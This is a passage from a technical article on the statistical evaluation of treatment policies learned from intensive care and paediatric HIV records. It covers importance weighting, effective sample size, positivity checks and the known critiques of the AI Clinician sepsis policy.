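$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, E_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\bigl[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\bigr],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. For each recorded step, the program takes the reward $r$ and the state $s'$ that the patient reached next. It adds its current estimate of what the policy's own treatment would be worth in $s'$, fits the Q-function to these sums, and repeats. The policy's value is the average Q-value of its first treatment over all patients. The AI Clinician's learning formula took the highest Q-value in the next state, whereas this one takes the Q-value of whatever the policy prescribes.

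Suppose the state in the invented unit is current blood pressure and the policy is "never treat". As before, two thirds of the patients with low evening pressure and no evening drug survived, which gives a Q-value of 66.7%. With normal evening pressure and no drug, 528 of 570 survived, or 92.6%. In the morning, 100 patients had low pressure and went without the drug, and by evening 40 of them had normal pressure and 60 had low. Their morning Q-value is therefore

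$$0.4 \times 92.6\% + 0.6 \times 66.7\% \approx 77.1\%.$$

The same calculation gives 88.3% for patients who started with normal pressure, and the average over all thousand patients is 83.8%.

Fitted Q-evaluation ignores the recorded outcomes of the sixty patients in the row with the empty cell and gives them a 66.7% chance of survival, although none of the patients used to calculate that figure had been low all day without treatment. For "treat when low", the method gives 88.9%, close to the 88.5% from the full histories. So far, the four methods tried on "never treat" have given estimates of 69.9%, 83.8%, 87.9% and 92% from the same thousand records.

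Avoiding weights makes the estimate more stable when a policy departs far from doctors' habits, but the estimate can look equally stable when the model is extrapolating. A neural network returns a Q-value for every treatment, including those that no similar patient received, whereas a table of counts would show an empty cell. Avoiding weights also does not remove bias in the reward. In a Korean stroke registry, Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, chose fitted Q-evaluation as the least problematic method, but the learned policy's apparent advantage faded once the reward no longer reflected how ill patients had been on arrival.

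Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches by starting from the model's prediction and correcting it with the model's weighted errors on matching patients. The correction can make up for a poor model when there are enough matches, but with almost none, the estimate is essentially the model's prediction, plus noise if one of the few matches has a very large weight.

### Effective sample size

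The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate the same precision as the weighted sample. The usual formula is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The formula returns the number of patients if they all have the same weight, and a number close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest.

Suppose again that one of the sixty patients accidentally missed the evening dose. Then 451 patients match "never treat":

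| Blood pressure | Patients | Weight of each | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal all day | 400 | 1.25 | 500 | 625 |
| low in the evening only | 20 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| low in the morning only | 30 | 5.33 | 160 | 853 |
| low all day | 1 | 240 | 240 | 57,600 |
| total | 451 | | 1,000 | 59,578 |

The effective sample size is $1{,}000^2 / 59{,}578$, or about 17. The last patient accounts for 97% of the denominator. The 650 patients who match "treat when low" have an effective sample size of 588.

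However, the formula can make an estimate look far more precise when relevant records are missing. Without the accidental patient, the sum of weights is 760 and the effective sample size rises to 292, although the records then contain nothing about a quarter of the patients whom the policy would affect. The gap shows in the sum of weights, which should be close to the number of patients. Weighted importance sampling divides by that sum, so the final estimate hides the gap.

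### Twenty-five matching patients

Gottesman and colleagues applied these methods to a sepsis policy built much like the AI Clinician. They split their patients at random 50 times, using 80% to learn a policy and the remaining 3,855 to evaluate it. On average, the doctors' treatment matched the learned policy throughout the stay for only 25 of the 3,855. They call this count the effective sample size, though the formula for effective sample size would give at most 25, and less if the patients' weights differed.

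These 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Short stays match more easily because they contain fewer decisions on which the clinicians and the policy can differ. In theory the weights compensate by giving a long matching stay a very large weight, but a sample of this size may contain no such stay.

Choosing a policy closer to what doctors do helps only a little. Gottesman and colleagues also tested a policy that always gives the doctors' most common treatment in each state, which is as close to the doctors' choices as a policy with one fixed treatment per state can be. On average, 167 patients' treatment matched this policy, and their stays lasted six steps.

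With so few matches, the methods gave very different estimates of the learned policy's value. The unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. An estimate from the learned model alone was steady but far too optimistic, at 70. With discounting, the doctors' actual results correspond to a value of about 30, and a value of 50 would mean that nobody died. A value of 70 would also require patients to leave in about half the usual time.

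With a weighted doubly robust method, the learned policy scored higher than the doctors, and the estimates varied fairly little across the 50 splits. When the team used weighting without the model, the estimates varied more and the advantage disappeared. The advantage therefore probably arose because the model overestimated the learned policy's value, which raised the doubly robust estimates too.

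Adding more patients of the same kind would help slowly. At 25 matches per 3,855 patients, a thousand matches would take about 154,000 patients, and most of the matching stays would still be short. The review *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* adds that patients from other hospitals may contribute nothing if their doctors did not treat them as the policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that give several treatments a probability above zero, so that fewer weights are zero. This does not guarantee a usable sample. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* describes a policy that assigns a probability to each of the 25 dose combinations, but notes that multiplying the ratios over a stay can concentrate the weight on a few patients. It reports the policy's value using doubly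 robust and fitted Q-evaluation.

### Why giving no drugs scores well

In the weighting results of Gottesman and colleagues, the best policy seemed to be one that never gave fluids or vasopressors. The 2018 paper on the AI Clinician had a similar result. Its developers rebuilt their model 500 times and compared the estimated values of the doctors' policy, the learned policy, random treatment and no drugs. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that in most of the 500 rounds the no-drug policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy.

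This happens because any patient who received either drug at any step gets a weight of zero. The estimate therefore rests on patients who doctors never thought needed treatment, and most of them survive. A correct calculation would also give large weights to very ill patients who went untreated, but the records contain few or none because doctors treat nearly all very ill patients. This is the same problem as the empty cell in the invented unit, and it has the same effect on the ranking.

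Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician benefits in a similar way. Some patients die even though their doctors do everything right. Those deaths count against the doctors, but not against a learned policy that disagreed with them at some point in the stay. A policy can therefore look good by departing from normal care in the hardest cases. Gottesman and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in learned policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients, nearly all of whom had received aggressive treatment and many of whom had died. Weighting cannot penalise such advice, since hardly any patients received it.

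To look at the recommendations themselves, Jeter and colleagues built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. Mortality in this group was 40%, and the evaluation suggested that the best learned policy would reduce it to about 30%. But in one patient they plotted, blood pressure stayed below the recommended target for much of a fifteen-hour period while the policy recommended no treatment.

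In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agree that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients and so should not be compared with the others. They deny that the AI Clinician has the same advantage. If there were a strong bias towards healthy, untreated patients, they argue, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They also object that Jeter and colleagues used a different model, a small and selected group of patients, and a single example in which the doctors' behaviour was hard to understand.

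The last objection is fair, since one patient treated by a different model is little evidence about the AI Clinician. The argument about doses is weaker because choosing the doses and evaluating them were separate stages. The AI Clinician chose its doses from counts of what happened after each treatment. Its developers used the weights only afterwards, to estimate how good those choices were. A policy that recommends plenty of vasopressors can still get a misleadingly high score if the few patients who match it were likely to survive anyway. Comparing how ill the matching patients were on arrival with how ill everyone else was would show whether this happened.

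Chance may also have helped the final policy. According to Jeter and colleagues, the developers picked it from the 500 candidates because it had the highest estimated value. If those estimates are noisy, picking the highest favours a policy that looks good by chance, for the same reason that the AI Clinician favoured doses that looked good by chance.

Some studies avoided weights by using a simpler chart of mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, the curve is U-shaped, and researchers have read this as evidence for the policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew the chart for a policy that recommends random doses and one that recommends no drugs, and both produced the same U. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the dose whatever the policy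 recommends. Because a few doses are very large, most recommended doses lie close to zero on the chart's scale, and one policy's curve looks much like another's.

Komorowski and colleagues point out that their own published charts averaged the differences over a stay, so a patient who received a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little counted as having followed the policy perfectly. Of 26 reinforcement-learning studies of real intensive care patients in the 2023 review, 13 used such charts, and nine of those used no other evaluation. The review recommends avoiding the method because it ignores confounding.

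### Rankings that changed with the measure

By 2024, researchers had published many sepsis policies, with different rewards and evaluation methods. To test how much these choices mattered, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared ten policies on the MIMIC-III sepsis records. Five were simple baselines, including random doses, no drugs and maximum doses for everyone. One was a network trained to imitate the doctors, and four came from reinforcement learning. The team scored them with nine measures, in 13 patient groups and under three rewards, each with five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Some measures estimated a policy's value, and others its agreement with the doctors.

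The best policy depended on the reward. Under a reward based on an early warning score for deterioration, a standard Q-learning network won most often. Under a reward based only on survival, conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the records, did best. Under a third reward, based on organ failure and blood lactate, the imitation network won more often than any of the reinforcement-learning policies.

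Baselines sometimes outscored the learned policies too. With the early warning reward, the doctors' own average was −4.39, where values closer to zero are better. Under weighted importance sampling, random doses scored −3.84 and another simple baseline scored −3.78, marginally ahead of the best learned policy at −3.79. Three different policies, including the no-drug one, all scored −4.58, probably because the same few patients carried nearly all the weight for each. The doubly robust method did no better. It scored maximum doses for everyone at −0.19 and placed all ten policies far above the doctors, which is a good reason to distrust it here.

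Luo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the estimated propensities. The smallest propensities produce the largest weights, and the model of the doctors' behaviour tended to estimate these least accurately. The team tried adjusting the model so that its probabilities would better match observed frequencies, but this pushed more of the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the largest weights grew even larger.

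The paper recommends always including simple baselines, such as random treatment, when evaluating policies. If random treatment outscores intensive care doctors, something is wrong with the evaluation. But a method that ranks the baselines last may still be wrong about a learned policy that doctors seldom followed.

### Testing the weights before looking at outcomes

A covariate balance check tests propensities without using outcomes. If the propensities are right, weighting should make patients who received different treatments similar in their recorded characteristics. In the invented unit, 83% of the patients who received the drug in the morning had low pressure, compared with 16% of those who did not. Each of the 300 treated patients with low pressure has a weight of $1/0.75$, and each of the 100 untreated ones has a weight of $1/0.25$. The groups balance because each then represents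 400 patients with low pressure out of 1,000. If the analyst had wrongly assumed a propensity of 0.36 for everyone, the treated group would have represented 833 patients with low pressure and the untreated group 156.

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the standard sepsis problem, with four-hour steps, up to 18 decisions and 25 dose combinations. They compared groups of patients who had received different sequences of treatments up to step $t$. For a characteristic $k$, such as heart rate, and two sequences $a'$ and $a''$, the measure is

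$$D_t(k) = \frac{\lvert \hat\mu_{a'}(k) - \hat\mu_{a''}(k) \rvert}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{a'}(k)/n + \hat\sigma^2_{a''}(k)/n}},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the weighted average in each group, $\hat\sigma^2$ its variance across patients and $n$ the number of patients. Statisticians commonly accept a value below 0.25. The team also asked whether weighting at least improved the balance compared with no weights.

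The weights did not meet the 0.25 threshold. In patients held out for testing, weighting improved the balance for only about the first two decisions. When the team kept only the fluid doses, reducing the treatments from 25 to five, weighting improved the balance for the first four.

The measure appeared to recover at later steps only because its denominator grew faster than its numerator, the difference between the groups, which was itself growing out of control. The variances of the groups became so unequal that their ratio diverged by the fourth time step with 25 treatments, and by the fifth with fluids only. Some variances became too large for the computer to store, and leaving out those comparisons distorted the averages further. Four decisions with 25 options each allow 390,625 possible sequences, far more than there are patients, so the weights at this point depend on groups with almost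 no patients.

The usual remedies for extreme weights, capping them or dividing them by their average as weighted importance sampling does, made the test misleading in another way. Both suggested that weighting improved the balance throughout the stay. After enough steps, however, every weight reaches the cap, so all patients have the same weight and the weighted comparison equals the unweighted one. Dividing by the average has a similar effect once each sequence has hardly any patients left. An analyst who used either remedy could mistake a lack of information for a successful check.

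Spear and colleagues conclude that either the existing sepsis studies carry a high risk of bias or the balance check does not work over so many decisions, but they cannot say which. Wrong propensities, missing confounders and the noise from enormous weights would all make the weighted groups differ, and by the fourth step the noise is too large for the test to tell these causes apart. In both cases the studies lack evidence that their estimates are sound. Passing the check would not have proved the estimates sound, because balance is necessary but not sufficient.

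Some of the imbalance may come from the propensity models. The earlier studies that describe patients by continuous measurements had not built any, so Spear and colleagues built their own, which predicted the doctors' choices among 25 combinations only moderately well. A better model might extend the balance by a few steps, but that would not validate the earlier studies, which never checked for balance. Shortening the stays to between two and 13 decisions sometimes extended the balance, but only by one step.

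### Shorter and longer time steps

The length of a time step determines how many decisions a patient's record contains, and therefore how many have to match the policy. An 80-hour record has ten decisions with eight-hour steps and 80 with one-hour steps. If each decision had an independent 90% chance of matching, 35% of records would match the policy on all ten decisions, but only 0.02% would match on all 80.

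Sun and Tang measured the effect by learning and evaluating policies with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. They used weighted importance sampling, capped the largest weights, and softened each policy so that 10% of its choices followed the doctors' estimated pattern, which keeps one disagreement from reducing a weight to zero. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value can be read as a survival percentage. The doctors' value was 94.1. The table shows results for policies learned and tested at the same step length, using the more stable version of the learning method.

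| Step length | Decisions in 80 hours | Effective sample size | Weighted importance sampling (95% interval) | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 48 | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) | 94.4 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 81 | 95.2 (92.6 to 97.1) | 95.4 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 162 | 94.9 (92.5 to 96.7) | 95.3 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 306 | 94.1 (92.0 to 95.7) | 96.7 |

The effective sample size, out of roughly 2,760 test patients, nearly doubles each time the step length doubles. It falls much less at short steps than the calculation with independent decisions suggests, because doctors often leave a dose unchanged for hours, so a policy that agrees with them in one hour will probably agree in the next. The two adjustments to the weights also help. Part of the pattern arises because Sun and Tang considered only policies above a minimum effective sample size, which they set by hand, from 40 for one-hour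 steps to 275 for eight-hour steps.

All four intervals include the doctors' 94.1, so none of these policies is clearly better than ordinary care by weighted importance sampling. The one-hour policy scores highest and the eight-hour policy lowest by that method, but the reverse is true by fitted Q-evaluation. The rows use differently prepared versions of the same records, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

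To compare the policies more fairly, Sun and Tang translated each policy's doses so that they could test it on records with other step lengths. On one-hour records, the policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps scored 95.8 and 96.3, while the eight-hour policy scored 93.3 with a similar effective sample size. On four-hour records, the policies learned with one-hour, two-hour and four-hour steps all scored about 94.9. These results modestly support Jeter and colleagues' criticism that four-hour steps are too coarse. Shorter steps seem to help a policy make hourly decisions, but hourly records also provide the least evidence for judging it.

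Sun and Tang found that, among hundreds of candidate policies, estimated survival was close to 100% where the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew. The highest score on the two-hour test records, 96.9, went to a policy with an effective sample size of 2.2. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the same policy 94.6, with an interval only about a quarter of a point wide. Intervals from that method are narrow because every patient contributes to the estimate, and they do not account for the possibility that the model is wrong. For the one-hour policy in the table, the interval ran from 94.7 to 94.9 and did not contain the method's estimate of 94.4.

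## Finding unsupported patient groups in a study of HIV treatment for children

A small effective sample size shows that few patients match a policy, but it doesn't show what the missing patients have in common. Researchers need to know that before they can ask a doctor why such patients went untreated or decide whether to exclude them. Chatton, Schomaker and colleagues (2024), in *Is checking for sequential positivity violations getting you down?*, developed an algorithm that searches records for groups of patients who hardly ever received the treatment under study, and tried it on children with HIV.

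### Four rules for starting treatment

HIV destroys CD4 cells, and antiretroviral therapy keeps the virus from multiplying. Doctors used to start a child on the therapy only after the CD4 count had fallen below a critical value or the child had become seriously ill. In late 2015 the World Health Organization recommended immediate treatment for everyone. In *Using Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Complex Settings with Dynamic Interventions*, Schomaker, Luque-Fernandez and colleagues (2018) point out that a trial of delayed treatment is therefore no longer ethical, although questions about long-term effects and drug toxicity remain. They used the records of 2,604 children in eight African countries to estimate how different rules for starting treatment would affect growth over 30 months.

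Chatton and colleagues reanalysed part of this study, covering 2,352 children in South Africa, Malawi and Zimbabwe. The children were between one and four years old at their first visit, and the records describe them again after 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The outcome was height for age. The team checked the data for four rules:

- start treatment at once;
- never start;
- start when the CD4 count is below 750 cells per microlitre or the CD4 percentage (the share of CD4 cells among the lymphocytes) is below 25% (the "750 rule");
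- start when the count is below 350 or the percentage below 15% (the "350 rule").

Children in these records stayed on treatment once they started. With decisions at 1, 3, 6 and 9 months, a child can have only five treatment sequences, instead of the 16 possible with free switching. This makes the case easier than sepsis.

### How the algorithm searches

The algorithm, sPoRT (sequential positivity regression trees), extends the earlier PoRT, which handles a single treatment decision. A regression tree splits patients into two groups by one characteristic, at the value that best separates the treated from the untreated, then splits each group again. Each group has a short description, such as "CD4 percentage of at least 30 at the first visit", and a proportion of treated patients.

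PoRT first grows one tree for each characteristic and flags any sufficiently large group in which too few patients received the treatment. It then drops the characteristics that produced a flag and grows a tree for every pair of the remaining ones, then for every trio, up to a limit the analyst sets.

Chatton and colleagues set the limit at two characteristics and the minimum size of a group at 5% of the children in the sample. For the lowest acceptable share of treated children they used

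$$\beta = \frac{5}{\sqrt{n}\,\ln n},$$

where $n$ is the number of children in the sample. The formula comes from work on capping propensities in studies with a single decision, where it minimises the mean squared error of the estimate. Chatton and colleagues note that the best threshold for repeated decisions may be different. For the 794 children in the six-month sample for the 750 rule it gives

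$$\beta = \frac{5}{28.2 \times 6.68} \approx 0.027,$$

or 2.7%.

sPoRT repeats this search at each visit. At six months, for example, it takes the untreated children who should start under the 750 rule and looks for groups in which hardly any did. Then it takes the untreated children who should wait and looks for groups in which hardly any waited.

Strictly, sequential positivity concerns only patients who have followed the rule so far. An untreated child who has followed the 750 rule has never met its criteria before, and few such children remain after a couple of visits. Chatton and colleagues therefore included every untreated child who met the criteria at a given visit, even if the child had first met them earlier. This sample is much broader than the strict definition allows. At three months, only 206 untreated children did not meet the criteria, so at most 206 of the 794 children in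 the six-month sample had followed the rule until then. Under the rule, at least 588 should have started treatment earlier.

### What the search found

The algorithm flagged no groups for the "start at once" or "never start" rules. For "start at once", the team had to check only the first decision, because treated children stayed on treatment. The table shows the results for children who should have started treatment under the other two rules.

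| Visit | 750 rule: children | Threshold | Groups flagged | 350 rule: children | Threshold | Groups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2,060 | 1.4% | 0 | 1,164 | 2.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 1,346 | 1.9% | 0 | 720 | 2.8% | 0 |
| 6 months | 794 | 2.7% | 2 | 354 | 4.5% | 1 |
| 9 months | 565 | 3.3% | 13 | 226 | 6.1% | 7 |

No groups were flagged at any visit among children who should have waited. Each of the 23 flagged groups is defined by two characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would have found none of them.

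The first group flagged at six months consists of 43 children whose CD4 count at the first visit was below 1,600 and whose CD4 percentage was at least 30. (Every CD4 cut-off in the results is the square of a multiple of five, probably because the original study used the square root of the count.) By six months these children met the criteria for treatment, which Chatton and colleagues take as a sign that their health had declined quickly, but only 2.3% started treatment at that visit.

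But 2.3% of 43 is one child. If a second child had started treatment, the share would have been 4.7% and the algorithm would not have flagged the group. The other group at six months contains 40 children, one of whom started. Both groups require a CD4 percentage of at least 30 at the first visit, so they probably share many of the same children. Of the thirteen groups at nine months, three contain no child who started, nine contain one, and one contains two. One child can also determine whether a group meets the minimum size. That minimum is 5% of 794, or 39.7, so the algorithm would have ignored a group of 39 children in which nobody started.

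Chatton and colleagues note that in many of the groups, doctors seem to have been slow to treat fairly healthy children who had only just become eligible. This is plausible, and a doctor from one of the clinics could confirm or reject it, which would be impossible with a list of 43 small propensities.

### Pooling the visits

The team also ran the search on all visits together, which corresponds to estimating one propensity model for the whole study instead of one per visit. The algorithm flagged no groups under any rule in this search.

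Pooling cannot have added a treated child to the six-month group. The settings may explain part of the change. If each child counts once per visit, the sample for the 750 rule grows to 4,765 records, and the formula lowers the threshold to 0.9%. A group in which 2.3% started treatment would then pass. It would also be too small to flag, because it would have fewer than 238 records, which is 5% of the sample.

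The rest comes from the pooled model's assumption that children with the same measurements have the same chance of starting treatment at their one-month and nine-month visits. Children treated early can then stand in for similar children who went untreated later. This is a sensible use of the data if doctors made the decision in the same way at both visits. However, a child who has met the criteria for nine months without starting treatment may differ from one who met them last week in ways that the measurements do not capture. The Markov assumption filled the empty cell in the invented unit in the same way.

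Chatton and colleagues nevertheless suggest that pooled propensities may be preferable in this study, because they had already assumed that only recent treatment and measurements affect the decision to start. They also warn that pooling can cause bias when the relationships change over time. They suggest using the search by visit to see how far into follow-up an analysis can go before it depends heavily on pooling.

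### Looking at propensities and weights

*Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 intensive care studies, of which 20 reported some check for positivity violations. Eleven of those 20 did not mention the assumption by name. The standard check is to multiply each patient's estimated propensities across visits and look for very small products, or equivalently very large weights.

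Schomaker and colleagues did this for their 30-month study, modelling the propensities in three ways. The table shows how many children followed each rule to the end and what share of the estimated cumulative probabilities fell below 1%.

| Rule | Children who followed it | Combination of several models | Flexible curves | Simple regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never start | 292 | 0.7% | 68.5% | 100% |
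| 350 rule | 505 | 0% | 32.9% | 45.9% |
| 750 rule | 396 | 0.3% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| Start at once | 371 | 0% | 15.6% | 0% |

Depending on the model, "never start" has almost complete support or none. The average weight should be about 1. For this rule it was 0.97 with the combination of models, 8.96 with flexible curves and 11.21 with simple regression, which is a reason to trust the combination more. But an analyst who had fitted only the simple regression could not have made this comparison.

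Small cumulative probabilities also do not show what the children who have them share. For the 750 rule, Chatton and colleagues found cumulative probabilities at nine months between 0.0032 and 0.7152. A child at the bottom of that range would get a weight of about 310, but many characteristics contribute to that weight, and none stands out as the reason for it.

However, the products can reveal a problem that a search by visit misses. sPoRT did not flag "never start", although that rule had the least support in the original study. If 70% of untreated children stay untreated at each visit, the rule easily passes the check at every visit, but after ten visits only $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, remain untreated. The original study also covered 30 months, whereas the search stopped at nine. Chatton and colleagues recommend using both checks.

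The number of patients who match a treatment rule is a poor guide to how reliably the rule's effect can be estimated. Schomaker and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for which they knew the true effect of each rule. The estimates were most biased for the rule that the most simulated children followed to the end and the rule that the fewest followed. These two rules also had the highest proportions of children with very small cumulative probabilities.

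### A bootstrap test for bias

Petersen and colleagues proposed a more direct test, the parametric bootstrap. The analyst fits models of treatment and outcome to the records and uses them to simulate many new datasets. The fitted models also let the analyst calculate the true effect of a policy in the simulated data. The analyst then applies the planned estimator to each dataset and compares the average estimate with that true effect.

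This test can understate bias, as the example of sixty patients in the invented intensive care unit shows. The additive model, which adds the effects of two low blood pressure readings, put survival under "never treat" at 87.9%. In data simulated from that model, weighted importance sampling would still give about 92%, so the test would show a bias of about four points. If only 30% of the sixty patients would really have survived untreated, the true figure is 77.1% and the bias is 15 points. An analyst who used the additive model itself as the estimator would find no bias, because the same model generated the simulated patients.

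Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, add that the test applies to one estimator at a time, so a bad result could come from the data or the estimator. They regard it mainly as a warning sign. Chatton and colleagues would like a version for repeated decisions.

### What near-violations do, and what capping the weights does

Researchers cannot measure how much bias a gap causes from real records, because the true effect is unknown. *Positivity violations in marginal structural survival models with time-dependent confounding* (Spreafico, 2025) details the simulations mentioned earlier, in which small gaps destabilised weighted estimates. A marginal structural model describes how the average outcome depends on the sequence of treatments, and researchers usually fit it with weights.

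One set of simulations imitated a Swiss study of people with HIV, with up to 40 time points and a check-up at every fifth. As in the children's records, patients stayed on treatment once they had started. Spreafico varied the CD4 count below which a patient counted as being in poor health, and the share of patients who could go untreated while in poor health. The rest always started treatment at once. With a share of 100% there is no violation, and lower shares make untreated patients in poor health rarer.

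The bias and the variance both grew as the gap widened. Larger samples reduced the error from having few patients, but not the error caused by the gap. In the worst cases, only 5% or 10% of patients could go untreated when their CD4 counts were below a threshold of 300 or more. Estimated survival was then better for people who were never treated than for people who always were, although in the simulation people who were always treated actually survived better. The untreated patients left in such data are mostly healthy, as with the no-drug policy for sepsis.

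The most common form of capping, or weight truncation, sets every weight above the 99th percentile to the value at that percentile and every weight below the 1st percentile to the value at the 1st. In Spreafico's simulations, this always reduced the variance, and it also reduced the bias when the gap was moderate. The estimated survival curves were very close to the truth once 50% of patients could go untreated, compared with 80% without truncation. Tighter limits, at the 5th and 95th percentiles or the 10th and 90th, moved the curves away from the truth even when the gap was small. In the worst cases, any truncation made the reversal more pronounced.

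Spreafico concludes that truncating the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles helps when 30% to 50% of patients can go untreated, and that not truncating is better when at least 80% can. An analyst with real records does not know this share, so it is sensible to report results for several truncation limits.

Agreement between those results does not prove they are right, however. With the simple regression, Schomaker and colleagues estimated the average height score under "never start" at −2.05, meaning about two standard deviations below the average for the child's age. They had raised all cumulative probabilities below 1% to 1%. Every probability was below 1%, so each of the 292 children had a weight of 100. The 95% interval ran from −3.53 to −0.57. When they raised the limit to 5%, each child had a weight of 20. The estimate was again −2.05, since multiplying all weights by the same number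 does not change a weighted average. The interval, though based on the same 292 children, shrank to between −2.36 and −1.75, about a fifth of its former width, because its formula includes the size of the weights.

### Continuous doses

sPoRT handles treatments that a patient either receives or does not. When the treatment is a dose, no two patients may have received exactly the same amount, and a table of counts would consist almost entirely of empty cells. Whether a dose has support then depends on how close another record must be to count as evidence.

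Ring and Schomaker ask the analyst to decide this in advance. For each patient, they take the patient's own characteristics together with the dose that the policy would give, and add up the records in the neighbourhood, counting distant ones for less. With their standard choice of a bell-shaped curve, the number of "effective data points" for patient $i$ is

$$\text{EDP}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \prod_{m} 2^{-\left(\frac{x_{jm} - x^{*}_{im}}{h_m}\right)^2}.$$

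Here $x_{jm}$ is the value of characteristic or dose $m$ in record $j$, $x^{*}_{im}$ is the value for patient $i$ under the policy, and $h_m$ is the distance at which a record counts as half a patient. As a rule of thumb, they set $h_m$ to one standard deviation for patient characteristics and half a standard deviation for the dose. A record that differs by these distances in both weight and dose counts as a quarter of a patient.

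The example comes from CHAPAS-3, a trial of HIV drugs in children in Zambia and Uganda. Children who take the same dose of the drug efavirenz can have very different concentrations in their blood, because some break it down faster than others. Doctors aim for between 1 and 4 milligrams per litre twelve hours after a dose. The researchers wanted to know how often treatment would fail to suppress the virus if every child had a given concentration. Complete records existed for 58 children.

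At a concentration of 1 milligram per litre, four children had fewer than 1.4 effective data points. Three of them were the only children in the sample who had not taken their medicine as prescribed. Ring and Schomaker had decided that such children could not stand in for the others, or the others for them, so none of the three could have more than three effective data points. Aiming for a different concentration would not have solved this, because the sample had too few such children.

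When the analysis also separated children by how fast they break down the drug, it found a second gap, with almost no support for slow metabolisers at 1 milligram per litre. This is because their blood level cannot fall that low in twelve hours if they take the guideline dose. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) uses the same trial and notes that a child's metabolism and state of health make some concentrations impossible.

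The calculation needs no outcomes and no fitted model, so researchers can use it to choose between questions without being influenced by the answers. The result depends on the chosen distances, and Ring and Schomaker suggest halving them to see how much it changes. The calculation can overstate support when many records lie on one side of a point, since they show little about the other side. It can also understate support, because a patient who matches on 99 of 100 characteristics but differs in sex may not count at all.

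### Structural gap or chance

A group can appear to lack support by chance. If each of the 43 children had a 5% chance of starting treatment at six months, one or none would start 36% of the time, and the algorithm would flag the group although treatment was possible for every child. With a 10% chance, this would still happen 6% of the time. The search also covers many groups, because ten characteristics form 45 pairs and each pair has its own tree, so some low counts will appear by luck.

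One group flagged under the 350 rule at six months appears to be due to chance. It contains 26 boys whose height at their first visit was no more than one standard deviation below the average for their age, and one of them started treatment. It is hard to think of a reason for doctors to withhold treatment specifically from boys of roughly normal height.

A second group is more worrying. Under the same rule at nine months, twelve children had a CD4 count between 100 and 225 and a CD4 percentage below 15 at their first visit, and none of them started treatment at the nine-month visit. Chatton and colleagues cite this group as an example of sparse data, and if each child had a 20% chance of starting, there would be a 7% chance that none of the twelve did. But these children had gone untreated for nine months despite meeting even the stricter criteria since their first visit, so doctors cannot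 have been postponing treatment because the children were healthy. In 2013, only about a third of children with HIV in southern Africa were receiving therapy. If some families could not get to a clinic regularly, or a clinic had no drugs, more records from the same places would contain more untreated children like these.

In *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) make the judgement in an easier case. In a survey of students who had experienced violence as children, the algorithm flagged 57 whose parents had certain levels of education, because only 2% of them were highly religious. Since students can be highly religious whatever their parents' education, the team attributed the low share to chance and used a method that extrapolates.

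Ring and Schomaker doubt that the distinction between chance and structural gaps matters much for estimation, since both leave the same shortage of records in a given dataset. They are right about estimation, but the distinction also helps researchers decide what to do next. If the gap is due to chance, Chatton and colleagues prefer extrapolating with a model over weighting. If it is structural and present at the first visit, they would exclude the group from the study. If a structural gap arises later, they would change the rule so that it no longer requires a treatment the patient cannot get.

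Researchers would ideally measure the access to health care of children with HIV before the analysis, because the records do not show which children had a real chance of being treated.

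## Neural treatment policies kept close to what doctors did

Many later projects replaced the AI Clinician's table of 750 states with a neural network, which takes a patient's measurements directly, without grouping patients. Where a table would have an empty cell for an untried treatment, a network estimates a Q-value from patterns in the records of other patients who received other treatments.

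### How one bad guess reaches earlier decisions

Training moves the network's Q-value for each recorded step towards a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward at that step and $s'$ is the state the patient reached next. The network learns from outcomes only for treatments that patients received, but the maximum covers all treatments. If the network overrates a treatment that no patient in state $s'$ received, the maximum picks it, and the inflated value enters the target for the decision before. Nothing in the records can correct the mistake. Fujimoto and colleagues described this problem in 2019 and named it extrapolation error.

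The invented intensive care unit shows the effect with two decisions. Take the patients with low blood pressure in the morning. Of the 300 who received the drug then, 200 had normal pressure by evening, where the better choice was no further drug (85% survival), and 100 still had low pressure, where the better choice was the drug (70%). The Q-value of giving the drug in the morning is therefore 80%. Of the 100 who went without, 40 had normal pressure by evening (90% survival with either choice) and 60 had low pressure. All sixty received the evening drug, and 70% survived. The Q-value of withholding the drug in the morning is

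$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 70\% = 78\%,$$

so giving it is better by two points.

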